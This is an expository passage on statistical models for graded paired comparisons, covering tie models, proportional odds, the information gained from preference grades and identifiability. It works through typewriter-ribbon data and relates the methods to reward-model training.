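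Weng's thesis had already found similar problems. Weng applied the Glenn–David model to 12 experiments in which people compared coloured tiles at three levels of lightness, with 97 judgements per pair, and to four consumer studies from General Foods. With normal noise, the model failed a goodness-of-fit test at the 10% level in six of the colour experiments and one food study. Chance alone should have produced one or two such failures out of 16. The test can't distinguish a wrong τ from wrong spacing of the items, so it is weaker evidence against the shared cut-point than the two Barcelona pairs are. Weng mainly wanted to know whether an arcsine curve fitted better than the normal one. Glenn and David had proposed the arcsine curve because it made the estimates of τ and δ uncorrelated in large samples. The choice of curve made little difference, though the normal curve did slightly better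 in most of the colour experiments.

### The logistic versions: Rao and Kupper, and Davidson

In 1967 P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper did for the Bradley–Terry model what Glenn and David had done for Thurstone's. In terms of strengths W = e^u, they introduced a number θ of at least 1 and set

P(i preferred to j) = W_i / (W_i + θW_j).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by W_i gives 1/(1 + e^(−(δ − log θ))), which is σ(δ − log θ). So log θ corresponds to τ, and the cut-points are −log θ and log θ. Bradley describes log θ as a threshold reflecting the judge's power of discrimination. When θ is 1, the cut-points meet at 0 and the model reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

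Roger Davidson's model of 1970 has no band. It gives the tie a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the two items' strengths:

P(i preferred to j) = W_i / (W_i + W_j + ν√(W_iW_j)),
P(tie) = ν√(W_iW_j) / (W_i + W_j + ν√(W_iW_j)).

The constant ν sets how common ties are. In both models, a tie is most likely between equal items and becomes less likely as the difference between them grows.

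Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's differ in how ties affect the odds of winning. In Davidson's model the odds of a win for i against a win for j are W_i/W_j, whatever the value of ν. This follows R. Duncan Luce's principle that the relative odds of two options shouldn't depend on which other options are available. Someone who discards the ties and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the rest is therefore still estimating the right strengths, but with fewer data. Under Rao and Kupper's model, discarding the ties exaggerates the stronger item's lead. If one item is twice as strong as the other and θ = 2, the stronger item wins the decided comparisons at odds of 2.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

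For London and Paris, Davidson's formula gives a utility difference of log(186/91) = 0.71 and Rao and Kupper's gives 0.65. Both reproduce the three proportions exactly, because one pair supplies two independent proportions and each model has two adjustable parameters. Distinguishing the models requires data on several pairs. Bradley found that they give very similar results in applications and considered the choice between them a matter of intuitive appeal. Researchers have since used tie models to train reward models.

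All three papers on ties used the ribbon data as their example. The secretaries had given seven grades, and the models could accept three.

### Proportional odds

Peter McCullagh developed the general treatment of ordered answers. His paper *Logistic Model for Paired Comparisons with Ordered Categorical Data* (1977) dealt with a related problem, in which each pair supplies two ordered ratings instead of one graded comparison. For example, a rater might mark each of two summaries as poor, fair or good. With only two categories, his model becomes one that David Cox proposed for binary pairs in 1958.

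Agresti (1999), in *Modelling Ordered Categorical Data*, gives a simple estimate of the shift for data of this type. Each rater who marked the two items differently has a weight equal to the number of categories between the marks, and raters who gave both the same mark are excluded. The estimate is the logarithm of the ratio of the total weights on the two sides. For example, if 20 raters put the second summary one category higher and 5 put it two higher, the total on that side is 30. If 8 put it one lower and 1 put it two lower, the total on the other side is 10, and the estimated shift is log 3, or 1.1.

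In 1980, in *Regression Models for Ordinal Data*, McCullagh set out the cumulative link model in general form and recommended two versions as the most useful in practice, because they are the simplest to interpret. One of these is the ordered logit, which he named the proportional odds model. For graded comparisons it amounts to

log [P(grade ≤ j) / P(grade > j)] = a_j − δ.

The name comes from how δ affects the odds. Raising δ from 1 to 3 multiplies the odds of a grade above each cut-point by the same factor, e², or 7.4. With the cut-points used for the two goldfish poems, this 7.4-fold increase in the odds raises the chance of "much better" from 18.2% to 62.2%, and the chance of "slightly better" or higher from 62.2% to 92.4%.

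One number thus describes a shift along the whole scale, an assumption that data can contradict. Christensen tests it on 72 ratings of wine bitterness on a five-point scale, comparing wines made with and without contact between the juice and the grape skins. Splitting the scale at each of its four boundaries and fitting a separate binary regression to each split gives contact effects of 1.48, 1.10, 1.37 and 1.01 on the log-odds. Proportional odds requires these effects to be equal apart from sampling error, and with standard errors between 0.5 and 1.1, the differences could easily be due to sampling error. The combined model estimates the effect at 1.21 with a standard error of 0.45, which is smaller than the standard error of any of the four separate estimates.

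Under the cumulative model, estimates from a five-grade and an eight-grade scale are also comparable, provided the raters are equally noisy on both. If the model holds for seven grades, it still holds, with the same δ, after someone merges "slightly better" with "better", because merging two grades only removes the cut-point between them. Scheffé's averages lack this property, because merging two grades requires choosing a new score for the combined grade.

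The model is also easy to fit on a computer. With logistic or normal noise, its log-likelihood has a single peak, a result Christensen credits to two 1981 papers, so an algorithm that keeps increasing the likelihood can't get stuck at a lower peak. This is guaranteed only if the noise has the same distribution for every answer.

### Swapping the items

McCullagh designed his model for any ordered response, such as income bands. Gerhard Tutz applied its logistic form to graded comparisons in 1986, and Agresti developed the application in 1992, adding other link functions and an alternative model. Unlike an income band, the grade in a comparison reverses when the two items are swapped, so "A is much better than B" is the same judgement as "B is much worse than A".

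This fixes the cut-points in pairs. Let J be the number of grades. If the rater gives grade j or lower when A comes first, then with B first the grade must be J − j + 1 or higher. The two events are the same, so their probabilities are equal. The first has probability F(a_j − δ). In the second the utility difference is −δ, so its probability is

1 − F(a_(J−j) + δ).

For noise that is symmetric about zero, 1 − F(t) = F(−t), which turns this into F(−a_(J−j) − δ). Setting the two equal for every δ gives

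a_j = −a_(J−j).

A seven-grade scale therefore has three free cut-points instead of six. When J is even, the middle cut-point must equal its own negative, so it is zero. The six-grade scale of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which has no tie, would need only two free cut-points.

The derivation assumes that position makes no difference. If raters favour whatever they see first, Agresti's remedy is to add a constant to every cut-point, so the cut-points are no longer symmetric. Showing each pair equally often in both orders, as Scheffé did, doesn't quite remove the effect. Suppose δ = 1 and being shown first adds another 1. With binary answers, the better item wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, an average of 69%. Without a position effect it would win 73%. Pooling the two orders therefore gives an estimated lead of 0.80 instead of 1. Bradley notes that, in general,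 balancing is never exactly right under the models with order effects.

### Thirty secretaries and five ribbons

Agresti fitted the ordered logit to all 300 answers from the ribbon experiment. The model has seven free parameters, three for the cut-points and four for the utilities of the five ribbons, whose average is set to zero. The estimated cut-points are ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40. The estimated utilities are 0.887 for ribbon 3, 0.240 for ribbon 5, 0.117 for ribbon 1, −0.196 for ribbon 2 and −1.048 for ribbon 4, each with a standard error of about 0.13 or 0.14.

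For ribbons 3 and 4, δ = 0.887 + 1.048 = 1.935. The chance of a strong preference for ribbon 4 is σ(−2.40 − 1.935) = σ(−4.335), or 1.3%, which is an expected 0.4 of the 30 secretaries. The chance of a strong or moderate preference for ribbon 4 is σ(−0.83 − 1.935) = 5.9%, which leaves 4.6% for "moderate" alone. The same calculation gives the remaining rows, and the expected counts match those Agresti printed.

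| Answer | Upper cut-point a_j | P(this grade or lower) | P(this grade) | Expected out of 30 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong for ribbon 4 | −2.40 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Moderate for ribbon 4 | −0.83 | 5.9% | 4.6% | 1.4 | 1 |
| Mild for ribbon 4 | −0.37 | 9.1% | 3.1% | 0.9 | 0 |
| No preference | 0.37 | 17.3% | 8.2% | 2.5 | 3 |
| Mild for ribbon 3 | 0.83 | 24.9% | 7.6% | 2.3 | 1 |
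| Moderate for ribbon 3 | 2.40 | 61.4% | 36.5% | 11.0 | 13 |
| Strong for ribbon 3 | none | 100% | 38.6% | 11.6 | 12 |

The odds that a secretary prefers ribbon 3 to ribbon 4 at least moderately are e^(2 × 1.935), or about 48, times the odds that she prefers ribbon 4 to ribbon 3 at least moderately. Proportional odds means here that this factor is the same for "at least mild" and "strong" preferences.

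With normal noise, the cut-points are ±0.22, ±0.49 and ±1.38. Ribbon 3 leads ribbon 4 by 1.10, or about one standard deviation of the difference between two impressions. Dividing the logistic model's lead by 1.8, the usual factor for converting to the normal scale, gives a similar figure of 1.07.

### How wide is "moderate"?

On the logistic scale, a mild preference covers impressions from 0.37 to 0.83, a band 0.46 wide. A moderate preference covers 0.83 to 2.40, which is 1.57 wide, or 3.4 times as wide. Under the normal model, the ratio is 3.3. If the centre of each band is its typical value, a moderate preference represents an impression about 2.7 times as large as a mild one, whereas Scheffé's scores would make it twice as large.

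The raw counts support the same conclusion without any fitting. Over the whole experiment the secretaries answered "mild" 52 times and "moderate" 135 times. Part of that gap comes from pairs with a large utility difference, which tend to draw stronger answers. But ribbons 1, 2 and 5 are close in utility, and the three comparisons among them still drew 33 "moderate" answers and 19 "mild" ones. If the two bands were equally wide, such closely matched ribbons should have drawn more mild answers than moderate ones, because small perceived differences would be more common than large ones. The secretaries seem to have used "mild" only for a narrow range just beyond indifference.

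Scheffé's method did not misplace the ribbons, even though it used equal steps. The table puts the worst ribbon at 0 and the best at 100 so that the methods can be compared despite their different units. The last column gives results from the adjacent-categories model, which Agresti fitted as an alternative.

| Ribbon | Average scores | Ordered logit | Ordered probit | Adjacent categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
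| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 46 | 44 | 47 | 48 |
| 1 | 62 | 60 | 60 | 63 |
| 5 | 68 | 67 | 68 | 69 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The methods differ by at most four points, while a standard error on this scale is about seven. Unequal bands distort the meaning of a single answer, but an average over 30 noisy answers mixes grades from both sides of the scale, so the distortions largely cancel. Under the fitted ordered logit, the expected score is 1.02 when δ = 1 and 1.85 when δ = 2, which is close to a straight line. It then rises more slowly, reaching 2.74 at δ = 4, because it is nearing the top of the scale. No two ribbons are more than 1.935 apart, so the secretaries' comparisons all fall within the nearly linear range.

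Average scores are therefore fairly reliable when many people grade every pair and no item is far ahead. They are much less useful for interpreting a single grade, such as one secretary's "moderate", or for estimating the distance between two items when nearly everyone gives the top grade.

### Odds between neighbouring grades

The adjacent-categories model applies the logit to one grade against the next, where the ordered logit sets everything up to a cut-point against everything beyond it:

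log [P(grade = j) / P(grade = j + 1)] = b_j − d.

Here d is a utility difference and the b_j are constants that allow some grades to be chosen more often than others. Each step up the scale multiplies the odds in favour of the better item by the same factor, e^d. The constants have the same symmetry as the cut-points, b_j = −b_(J−j), but they aren't positions on a line and needn't rise in order. For the ribbons, the first three are −0.85, 0.83 and −0.54.

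The tie models are three-grade versions of the two families. The cumulative model with three grades is Glenn and David's if the noise is normal and Rao and Kupper's if it is logistic. The adjacent-categories model with three grades is Davidson's. Dividing his formulas gives odds of e^(δ/2)/ν for a win against a tie and νe^(δ/2) for a tie against a loss, so half the utility difference, δ/2, enters the log-odds at each step. With two grades, the cumulative model is Thurstone's Case V for normal noise and the Bradley–Terry model for logistic noise, and the adjacent-categories model is also Bradley–Terry.

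For ribbons 3 and 4, d = 0.270 + 0.340 = 0.610. "Mild for 4" and "mild for 3" are two steps apart, and the constants between them cancel by symmetry, so the odds of a mild preference for ribbon 3 against a mild preference for ribbon 4 are e^(2 × 0.610) = 3.4. The moderate grades are four steps apart, so their odds are the square of this, 11.5. The strong grades are six steps apart, so their odds are the cube, 38.9. These odds are easier to explain than a cumulative odds ratio because they concern one answer at a time.

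The model also justifies adding up scores. When the steps are equal, the maximum-likelihood utilities make every item's expected total score equal its actual total. The total score plays the same role as the number of wins in the Bradley–Terry model. Agresti notes that this method and Scheffé's always rank the items in the same order if they use the same scores, even though Scheffé's treats the grades as normal measurements and this one treats them as categories.

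Equal steps are again an assumption, so Agresti also estimated the scores from the data. With "strong" fixed at 3, the estimates were 2.32 for "moderate" and 1.93 for "mild". The resulting odds for ribbon 3 over ribbon 4 differ a good deal from the others. The ordered-logit figures are derived from the probabilities calculated above.

| Model | Odds, mild | Odds, moderate | Odds, strong |
|---|---|---|---|
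| Adjacent categories, equal steps | 3.4 | 11.5 | 38.9 |
| Adjacent categories, estimated steps | 8.1 | 12.4 | 25.9 |
| Ordered logit | 2.4 | 7.9 | 29.8 |
| Observed answers | 1 to 0 | 13 to 1 | 12 to 0 |

One mild answer and one moderate answer on the losing side can't settle much, and the other nine pairs don't help enough. Agresti measured fit with the statistic

G² = 2 Σ n log(n/m),

where n is the observed count in a cell of the table, m is the expected count, and the sum runs over all 70 cells. A model that is true should give a value near its degrees of freedom. Each of the ten pairs has six independent proportions, and seven fitted numbers leave 53. The adjacent-categories model scores 48.2, the ordered logit 49.8 and the ordered probit 54.8, all unremarkable. Treating the five ribbons as equally good would raise the ordered logit's figure by 82.7, so the data are quite able to reject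 a bad model. Estimating the steps lowers the adjacent-categories figure to 45.6 at the cost of two more numbers, an improvement that chance would match or beat about 27% of the time.

Since the three main models have equally many free parameters, their G² values can also be used to compare their likelihoods. The answers are about twice as probable under the adjacent-categories fit as under the ordered logit, a negligible difference. They are about 27 times as probable as under the ordered probit, which would be some evidence against the probit if the 300 answers were independent. But the answers came from 30 secretaries who each judged all ten pairs, and Agresti couldn't check how far each secretary's answers depended on one another because he didn't have their separate ratings. He points out that the estimated utilities remain sound in large samples if the model is right, but the standard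 errors don't. His small cola-tasting experiment with his own students showed that allowing for repeated raters can noticeably weaken the evidence. The cells also average only 4.3 answers, and the usual rule is to trust G² only when at least five are expected in each.

In his 1999 survey, Agresti reports that the cumulative and adjacent-categories logit models usually fit well in the same situations and lead to the same substantive conclusions. He suggests using the adjacent-categories model for statements about particular grades, and the cumulative model for statements about a hidden continuous variable or about groups of grades.

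Grades of preference strength are somewhat arbitrary, which is another reason to favour the cumulative model. If "moderate" and "strong" are merged in the ribbon data, the adjacent-categories fit implies odds of 16.6 in favour of ribbon 3 for the merged grade. But on the shorter scale, the same model with the same d would require odds of 11.5, the square of the odds for "mild". The model therefore can't hold on both scales with the same utilities, and a researcher who had printed five boxes on the form instead of seven would have measured a different distance between the same two ribbons.

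## 1993: How much information a grade adds to a choice

The secretaries chose among seven grades, while Thurstone's judges had only two answers. Extra grades have practical value in medicine because a trial that gets more information from each patient needs fewer patients. Whitehead (1993), in *Sample size calculations for ordered categorical data*, showed how to calculate the sample size for trials in which doctors grade outcomes on a scale such as very good, good, moderate or poor. His formula contains the expression 1 − Σ π_j³, where π_j is the share of patients in grade j. The same expression gives the amount of information that one graded comparison contributes to an estimate of δ.

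### Deriving the formula

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how much an answer helps in estimating δ. An answer is informative if its probability changes a lot when δ changes a little. If a rater would almost certainly answer "much better" at both δ = 8 and δ = 9, that answer barely helps to distinguish the two values. The Fisher information, I(δ), is the squared slope of the logarithm of each answer's probability as δ changes, averaged over the answers in proportion to how often they occur. When n is large, the best estimate of δ from n independent comparisons of the same pair has a standard error of about 1/√(nI(δ)).

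For the ordered logit with known cut-points, write F_j = σ(a_j − δ), so that π_j = F_j − F_(j−1). The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), which gives

dπ_j/dδ = −F_j(1 − F_j) + F_(j−1)(1 − F_(j−1)) = π_j (F_j + F_(j−1) − 1).

Dividing by π_j leaves the slope of the log-probability, F_j + F_(j−1) − 1. The average of F_j + F_(j−1) over the grades is Σ (F_j² − F_(j−1)²), which collapses to 1. The average squared slope is therefore

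I(δ) = Σ π_j (F_j + F_(j−1))² − 1.

The last step uses an identity that anyone can check by multiplying out:

3π_j (F_j + F_(j−1))² = 4(F_j³ − F_(j−1)³) − π_j³.

Summed over the grades, the differences of cubes also collapse to 1, and

I(δ) = (1 − Σ π_j³)/3.

With two grades, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the cubes of these probabilities sum to 1 − 3p(1 − p), so the information is p(1 − p), the familiar result for a binary choice.

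Since the cubes are positive, I(δ) stays below 1/3 on every scale, which is the information an analyst would get from seeing the impression δ + ε directly. A choice between two equal items gives 1/4, so near a tie a grade gives at most a third more information than a choice. Even at the limit, a single answer leaves a standard error of √3, or 1.7, which is nearly the whole distance between the best and worst ribbons. Analysts therefore still need to pool many pairs when they use grades.

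We can check this against the ribbon experiment. With five ribbons, 30 comparisons per pair and information of about 0.32 per comparison, each utility should have a standard error of √(4/(5² × 30 × 0.32)) = 0.129. Agresti reported 0.129 for ribbon 1 and at most 0.141 for the others. If the same secretaries had only chosen a ribbon from each pair, without grading their preference, the standard error would have been at least 0.146.

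In a trial with two equal groups, Whitehead's formula for the total number of patients, as White, Marley-Zagar and colleagues (2023), in *artcat*, restate it, is

N = 12 (z₁ + z₂)² / [θ² (1 − Σ π_j³)],

where θ is the log of the odds ratio between the treatments, and z₁ and z₂ are normal deviates that set the risks of a false alarm and of a miss. University of Virginia Library's *Power and Sample Size Calculations for Ordered Categorical Data* works through his first example. Doctors expect to grade 20% of untreated patients very good, 50% good, 20% moderate and 10% poor, and hope that treatment will raise the share graded good or better from 70% to 85%. The trial needs 187 patients. If the doctors recorded only whether each patient was at least "good", the same formula would require about 306.

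### Close pairs and distant pairs

The next table applies the information formula to the ribbon cut-points, ±0.37, ±0.83 and ±2.40. The five-grade column merges "strong" with "moderate" by removing the outer pair of cut-points.

| δ | Better item wins | Binary choice | Five grades | Seven grades | Seven grades ÷ binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.312 | 0.323 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.185 | 0.296 | 2.8 |
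| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 0.039 | 0.141 | 8.0 |

Binary choices give little information about the size of large differences. When δ rises from 4 to 5, the win rate rises only from 98.2% to 99.3%, while the share of top grades rises from 83% to 93%. Estimating a δ of 4 with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 906 binary choices, compared with about 114 grades.

Grades also saturate, but at larger differences than choices do. At δ = 6 a graded answer carries only 0.026 of information. For still larger differences, the ratio of its information to that of a choice levels off at e^2.40, or about 11, because only the top cut-point then matters.

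The biggest multiples also occur for pairs where the better item is obvious, so they help an analyst measure how far ahead that item is. Working out which item is better is mainly a problem for close pairs, where the gain is the modest one in the first row.

### Where the boundaries fall

Splitting a grade of probability π into two parts, x and π − x, adds πx(π − x) to the information. An even split adds π³/4, so halving a grade that raters use 60% of the time adds 0.054, and halving one that they use 10% of the time adds 0.00025. For other noise distributions, the online supplement to *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* proves that a new cut-point never lowers the information.

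The cubic rule explains the uneven reductions in sample size reported in *Sample sizes for cancer trials* (Julious, Campbell and colleagues, 2000). They planned a hypothetical trial using the anxiety scores of lung cancer patients. With two categories, clinical cases and everyone else, the trial needed 414 patients. Separating the 8% with normal scores from the borderline patients reduced this only to 400. Dividing the clinical cases, who made up 73% of the sample, reduced it to 310. Using 15 categories reduced it to 282, so adding the fourth category accounted for 90 of the total reduction of 132 patients.

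For a fixed number of grades, information is highest when raters use all of them equally often. With J such grades, the sum of cubes is 1/J² and the information is (1 − 1/J²)/3. Two grades reach 75% of the limit, three 89%, four 94%, five 96% and seven 98%. In his 1999 survey, Agresti gives the equivalent ratio of sample sizes, 0.75/(1 − 1/J²), and concludes that going beyond four or five categories gains little. The ribbon scale reaches 97% at δ = 0, slightly less than six equally used grades would.

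By the same arithmetic, a tie option loses little information. If the secretaries had picked a side according to the sign of their impression instead of answering "no preference", the information at δ = 0 would have risen by about 0.5%.

Agresti's rule of thumb suits trials, where the two treatments usually differ only slightly. Comparisons of AI responses can range from near-ties to a correct answer against a dangerous one, and a scale that is fine enough for near-ties may not extend far enough for large differences. Removing the outer ribbon cut-points reduces the information by 3% at δ = 0 and by 72% at δ = 4. Adding two more cut-points at ±4, for a grade such as "vastly better", would add almost no information for close pairs but would double it at δ = 4.

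In *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments*, Bürkner (2022) found the same pattern in simulations with normal noise and randomly placed cut-points. With ten grades, the typical comparison kept more than 85% of the information in the underlying impression if the cut-points were centred roughly on zero. Information approached the limit much more slowly when the cut-points were off centre or the two items were far apart.

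### The sign test and the Wilcoxon test

Two older tests show the same contrast without using cut-points. The sign test counts how many comparisons favour the first item. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks all the comparisons by the size of the difference, ignoring its direction, and then compares the ranks of those favouring the first item with the ranks of those favouring the second. Agresti points out that for two items the sign test is the natural test of the Bradley–Terry model, and that a model with many ordered grades behaves roughly like the Wilcoxon test. He expected the gain from using grades to be considerable for normal and logistic noise but gave no figures.

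They are easy to supply. If f is the density of the noise, the large-sample efficiency of the Wilcoxon test relative to the sign test is

3 (∫ f(t)² dt)² / f(0)².

For logistic noise, the integral is 1/6 and f(0) is 1/4, so the ratio is 4/3, which is also the limit of 1/3 divided by the binary value of 1/4. For normal noise, the ratio is 3/2.

The limit of a third more comes from the logistic link. Under normal noise, a choice between equal items keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the impression, so an ideal scale could add 57%. The cut-points that Agresti fitted with normal noise, ±0.22, ±0.49 and ±1.38, give a gain of 48% for equal items, compared with 29% under the logistic model. Since the two links fit most data about equally well, the size of the gain depends partly on an assumption that is hard to test.

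The derivation also gives the weight for each grade. Near δ = 0, an efficient analysis scores an answer by the slope F_j + F_(j−1) − 1, which is the grade's average rank in the Wilcoxon sense. *Statistical methods for ordered categorical data based on a constrained odds model* (Dark, Bolland and Whitehead, 2003) makes the corresponding link between proportional odds and the Mann–Whitney test, which compares two separate groups. On the ribbon scale, the slopes are 0.29 for "mild", 0.61 for "moderate" and 0.92 for "strong", a ratio of 1:2.1:3.2. Scheffé's scores of 1, 2 and 3 were therefore close to the best scores under the logistic model, even though the "mild" and "moderate" bands have unequal widths. With normal noise, the ratio would be 1:2.5:5.2, because a strong preference would be rarer.

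### Costs and assumptions

The payment question in Whitfill and Slocum's study added roughly 6–10% to the time spent on each pair, and choosing one of seven boxes is probably no harder than naming a sum. If asking for a grade adds no more time than that, the 29% gain at a tie would still be worth having.

The effect on reliability is less certain. *Ordinal Factor Analysis of Graded-Preference Questionnaire Data* (Brown and Maydeu-Olivares, 2018) recommends grades for personality questionnaires because binary choices give less reliable scores than ordinary ratings and people dislike making them. One test taker complained that the binary format "forced a choice between equally ranked options". The paper's experiment found similar results for graded comparisons and ordinary one-at-a-time ratings, but it didn't measure the gain over binary choices. *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High*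 (Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues, 2025) simulated graded comparisons under 960 conditions and found that more response categories generally gave more reliable scores, although simulated respondents apply their cut-points perfectly and people might not.

*Quantification of Errors in Ordinal Outcome Scales Using Shannon Entropy* notes that Whitehead's initial sample-size equation also has no term for errors in assigning categories, although a later example in his paper allows for them.

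All these gains depend on the assumption that one δ shifts the whole scale. Dark and colleagues consider proportional odds questionable for many clinical trials, and White and colleagues describe how readers could be misled when the assumption fails. Suppose a scale runs from death or disability, through a hospital stay with full recovery, to staying healthy at home. A treatment that prevents hospital stays but no deaths improves the average grade, and readers may wrongly conclude that it saves lives. Preference grades could mislead in the same way if raters used "slightly better" for style and "much better" for factual accuracy. A model that improved only its style would get a positive δ, and the formula would predict more "much better" grades than raters would give.

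Even when proportional odds holds, the analyst needs the right cut-points. If raters reserve the top grade for impressions above 2.9 and the analyst assumes 2.4, the estimate of δ from the frequency of top grades will be 0.5 too low. Collecting more grades shrinks the standard error but does not reduce this bias. A binary choice avoids this error because its cut-point is zero by symmetry, but it needs eight times as many answers at δ = 4.

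## 2001 to 2019: What graded comparisons can and cannot identify

More grades reduce random error, but they can't determine a quantity that doesn't affect them. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of that kind would determine it. One can check this on paper by changing the quantity, adjusting the others to compensate, and seeing whether the probability of any grade changes. If none does, both versions of the model fit every possible dataset equally well, so the quantity is not identifiable.

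### The origin, and a free constant for every prompt

Adding 5 to every item's utility doesn't change any comparison, because (u₁ + 5) − (u₂ + 5) = u₁ − u₂. As Cattelan points out, two people can give identical answers to every comparison even though one likes all the items and the other dislikes them all. Grading the comparisons doesn't solve this, since a poem that is "much better" than another may still be bad. Setting Milan's utility or the ribbons' average to zero was therefore only a convention. Finding a real zero point requires a different kind of question or an extra assumption.

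One convention is enough only if a chain of comparisons connects all the items. If one study compares five fruit juices and another compares five beers, each study has its own free constant, and nobody can say whether the best beer is better than the worst juice.

The training data for a reward model consist of many such separate studies, because raters normally compare responses to the same prompt. Let c(x) be any function of the prompt x, and replace the score r(x, y) with r(x, y) + c(x). Then

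[r(x, y₁) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₂) + c(x)] = r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂),

so the loss is the same whether c is 10 for poems and −10 for tax questions or the other way round. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another. A developer who keeps only the responses that score above a fixed threshold is relying on constants that come from the network's habits of generalisation and not from any rater. The constants do no harm in RLHF itself. Each one raises all the responses to a prompt equally, so the best policy stays the same, just as β log Z(x) cancels in DPO.

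In reward modelling, a response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses supply N/2 comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts this with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons. If each response had its own unrelated utility, the utilities would be identified only up to a separate additive constant for each pair. A reward model connects the pairs by computing all scores from shared features of the text. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical advantage in restricting comparisons to a single prompt. Comparisons across prompts would link the constants, but raters would have to answer a harder question, such as whether a poem satisfies its request better than a recipe satisfies a different request.

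### The unit

Let s be the scale of the noise, so that

P(grade ≤ j) = F((a_j − δ)/s).

Multiplying the cut-points, the utilities and s by the same number leaves the fraction unchanged, so analysts set s to 1 and measure everything in units of noise. Christensen notes in *Cumulative Link Models for Ordinal Regression with the R Package ordinal* that the original units would be identifiable if analysts could observe the hidden impression directly.

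A verbal label such as "much better" doesn't fix the unit of the scale, because its cut-point is rescaled along with all the other values. Ratios of distances on the scale can still be identified. The best typewriter ribbon scores 1.935 above the worst, and a moderate preference begins at a difference of 0.83, so the gap between the two ribbons is 2.3 times that threshold.

The arbitrary unit of the reward scores matters in RLHF because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. A reward model trained on more careful raters will have larger score differences than one trained on less careful raters with the same tastes, so if β is unchanged, it will push the language model further from the starting model.

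### A shift of all the cut-points

Swapping the two items reverses the grade, so the six cut-points on a seven-grade scale are symmetric about zero and only three are free. Once the noise scale is fixed, the data determine all three. In the ordered logit, the log-odds of grade j or lower are L_j = a_j − δ, where a_j is the cut-point and δ is the difference between the items' latent values. The log-odds at the mirrored cut-point are L_(7−j) = −a_j − δ. Half the difference between these log-odds is a_j, and half their sum is −δ.

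Suppose an analyst drops the symmetry assumption and finds cut-points of −2.7, −1.7, −0.7, 0.3, 1.3 and 2.3. These are the evenly spaced cut-points from the goldfish example, moved down by 0.2. The shift might look like a real taste for some of the items, but it has a different source. Let h be a bonus for whichever item comes first. When A comes first,

P(grade of A ≤ j) = F(a_j − (δ + h)) = F((a_j − h) − δ).

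When B comes first, the utility difference is −δ and B gets the bonus, so

P(grade of B ≤ j) = F((a_j − h) + δ).

The cut-points are a_j − h in both orders, so a common shift of −0.2 means that whichever item comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. A real preference for A would still benefit A when A came second, so it would be part of δ.

If A always comes first, the data determine only δ + h. With both orders, the two parts separate. If A's apparent lead is 1.2 when it comes first and 0.8 when it comes second, δ is 1 and h is 0.2. Three items in a fixed order can also reveal h, because

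(δ_AB + h) + (δ_BC + h) − (δ_AC + h) = h,

but this requires the utilities to add up exactly, and most responses in reward data never take part in such a triangle. Randomising the order is safer. Fang and colleagues draw a related distinction between features that change from one comparison to the next, such as position, and fixed features of an item, which merge with its utility.

A constant bonus moves the midpoint of every mirrored pair of cut-points by the same amount, so it cannot by itself explain inner cut-points centred on zero and outer ones centred on −0.4. Raters may, for example, give the first response the top grade too easily without favouring it in close cases.

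### Two covariance matrices that no comparison can separate

Thurstone's full law gives each item its own dispersion and each pair of items its own correlation. Cattelan gives an example of two quite different sets of values that lead to the same predictions for every comparison. The first six rows of the table describe the impressions of items A, B and C. The last four rows are calculated from the first six and describe the differences between impressions.

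| Quantity | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of A | 1 | 0.75 |
| Variance of B | 1 | 1.5 |
| Variance of C | 1 | 1.25 |
| Covariance of A and B | 0 | 0.125 |
| Covariance of A and C | 0 | 0 |
| Covariance of B and C | 0 | 0.375 |
| Variance of A − B | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of A − C | 2 | 2 |
| Variance of B − C | 2 | 2 |
| Covariance of A − C and B − C | 1 | 1 |

The first version is Thurstone's Case V, with equal and independent noise. In the second, impressions of B have twice the variance of impressions of A, but the variance of A − B is still 0.75 + 1.5 − 2 × 0.125 = 2. Since a rater's grade depends only on the difference between the two impressions, neither binary nor graded answers can distinguish the two versions.

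One can think of the second version as the first with a passing mood added to all three impressions. If the mood has a variance of 0.25, and its covariances with the original impressions of A, B and C are −0.25, 0.125 and 0, it produces the second set of values. The mood shifts all three impressions by the same amount, so it cancels in every comparison.

Comparisons can therefore show that a pair is hard to judge without showing which of the two items is ambiguous. Cattelan reports a 2003 result that a Thurstonian model of n items with an extra error for each pair needs n + 2 constraints. One sets the origin, one sets the unit, and the other n apply to the covariances. With five ribbons, the model has 5 utilities, 15 variances and covariances, and 1 variance for the extra error. The analyst has to fix 7 of these 21 numbers by convention, so an estimated correlation between two items depends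 partly on the convention.

### How a tie option reveals noise

Grades can, however, identify the combined noise of a pair. A utility difference of 1 with noise 1 gives the same binary choice probabilities as a difference of 3 with noise 3, but the probabilities differ if raters can also choose a tie, with shared cut-points at −0.5 and 0.5.

| Pair | δ | s | First wins, binary choice | Worse | About the same | Better |
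|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small difference, little noise | 1 | 1 | 73.1% | 18.2% | 19.5% | 62.2% |
| Large difference, much noise | 3 | 3 | 73.1% | 23.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |

Noisy impressions spread over a wider range, so fewer of them land in the tie band. We can recover s and δ from the second row's log-odds, which are −1.167 for "worse" and −0.833 for "worse or the same". These are 0.333 apart, while the cut-points are 1 apart, so s = 1/0.333 = 3. Their midpoint is −1, which gives δ = 3.

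In the Vienna survey, 22% of students were undecided between Milan and Barcelona, but only 8% between St. Gallen and Barcelona. With normal noise, the two boundaries of the tie band are 0.566 standard deviations apart for the first pair and 0.207 for the second. If the band has the same width for both pairs, the standard deviation of the noise is 2.7 times as large for the second pair as for the first.

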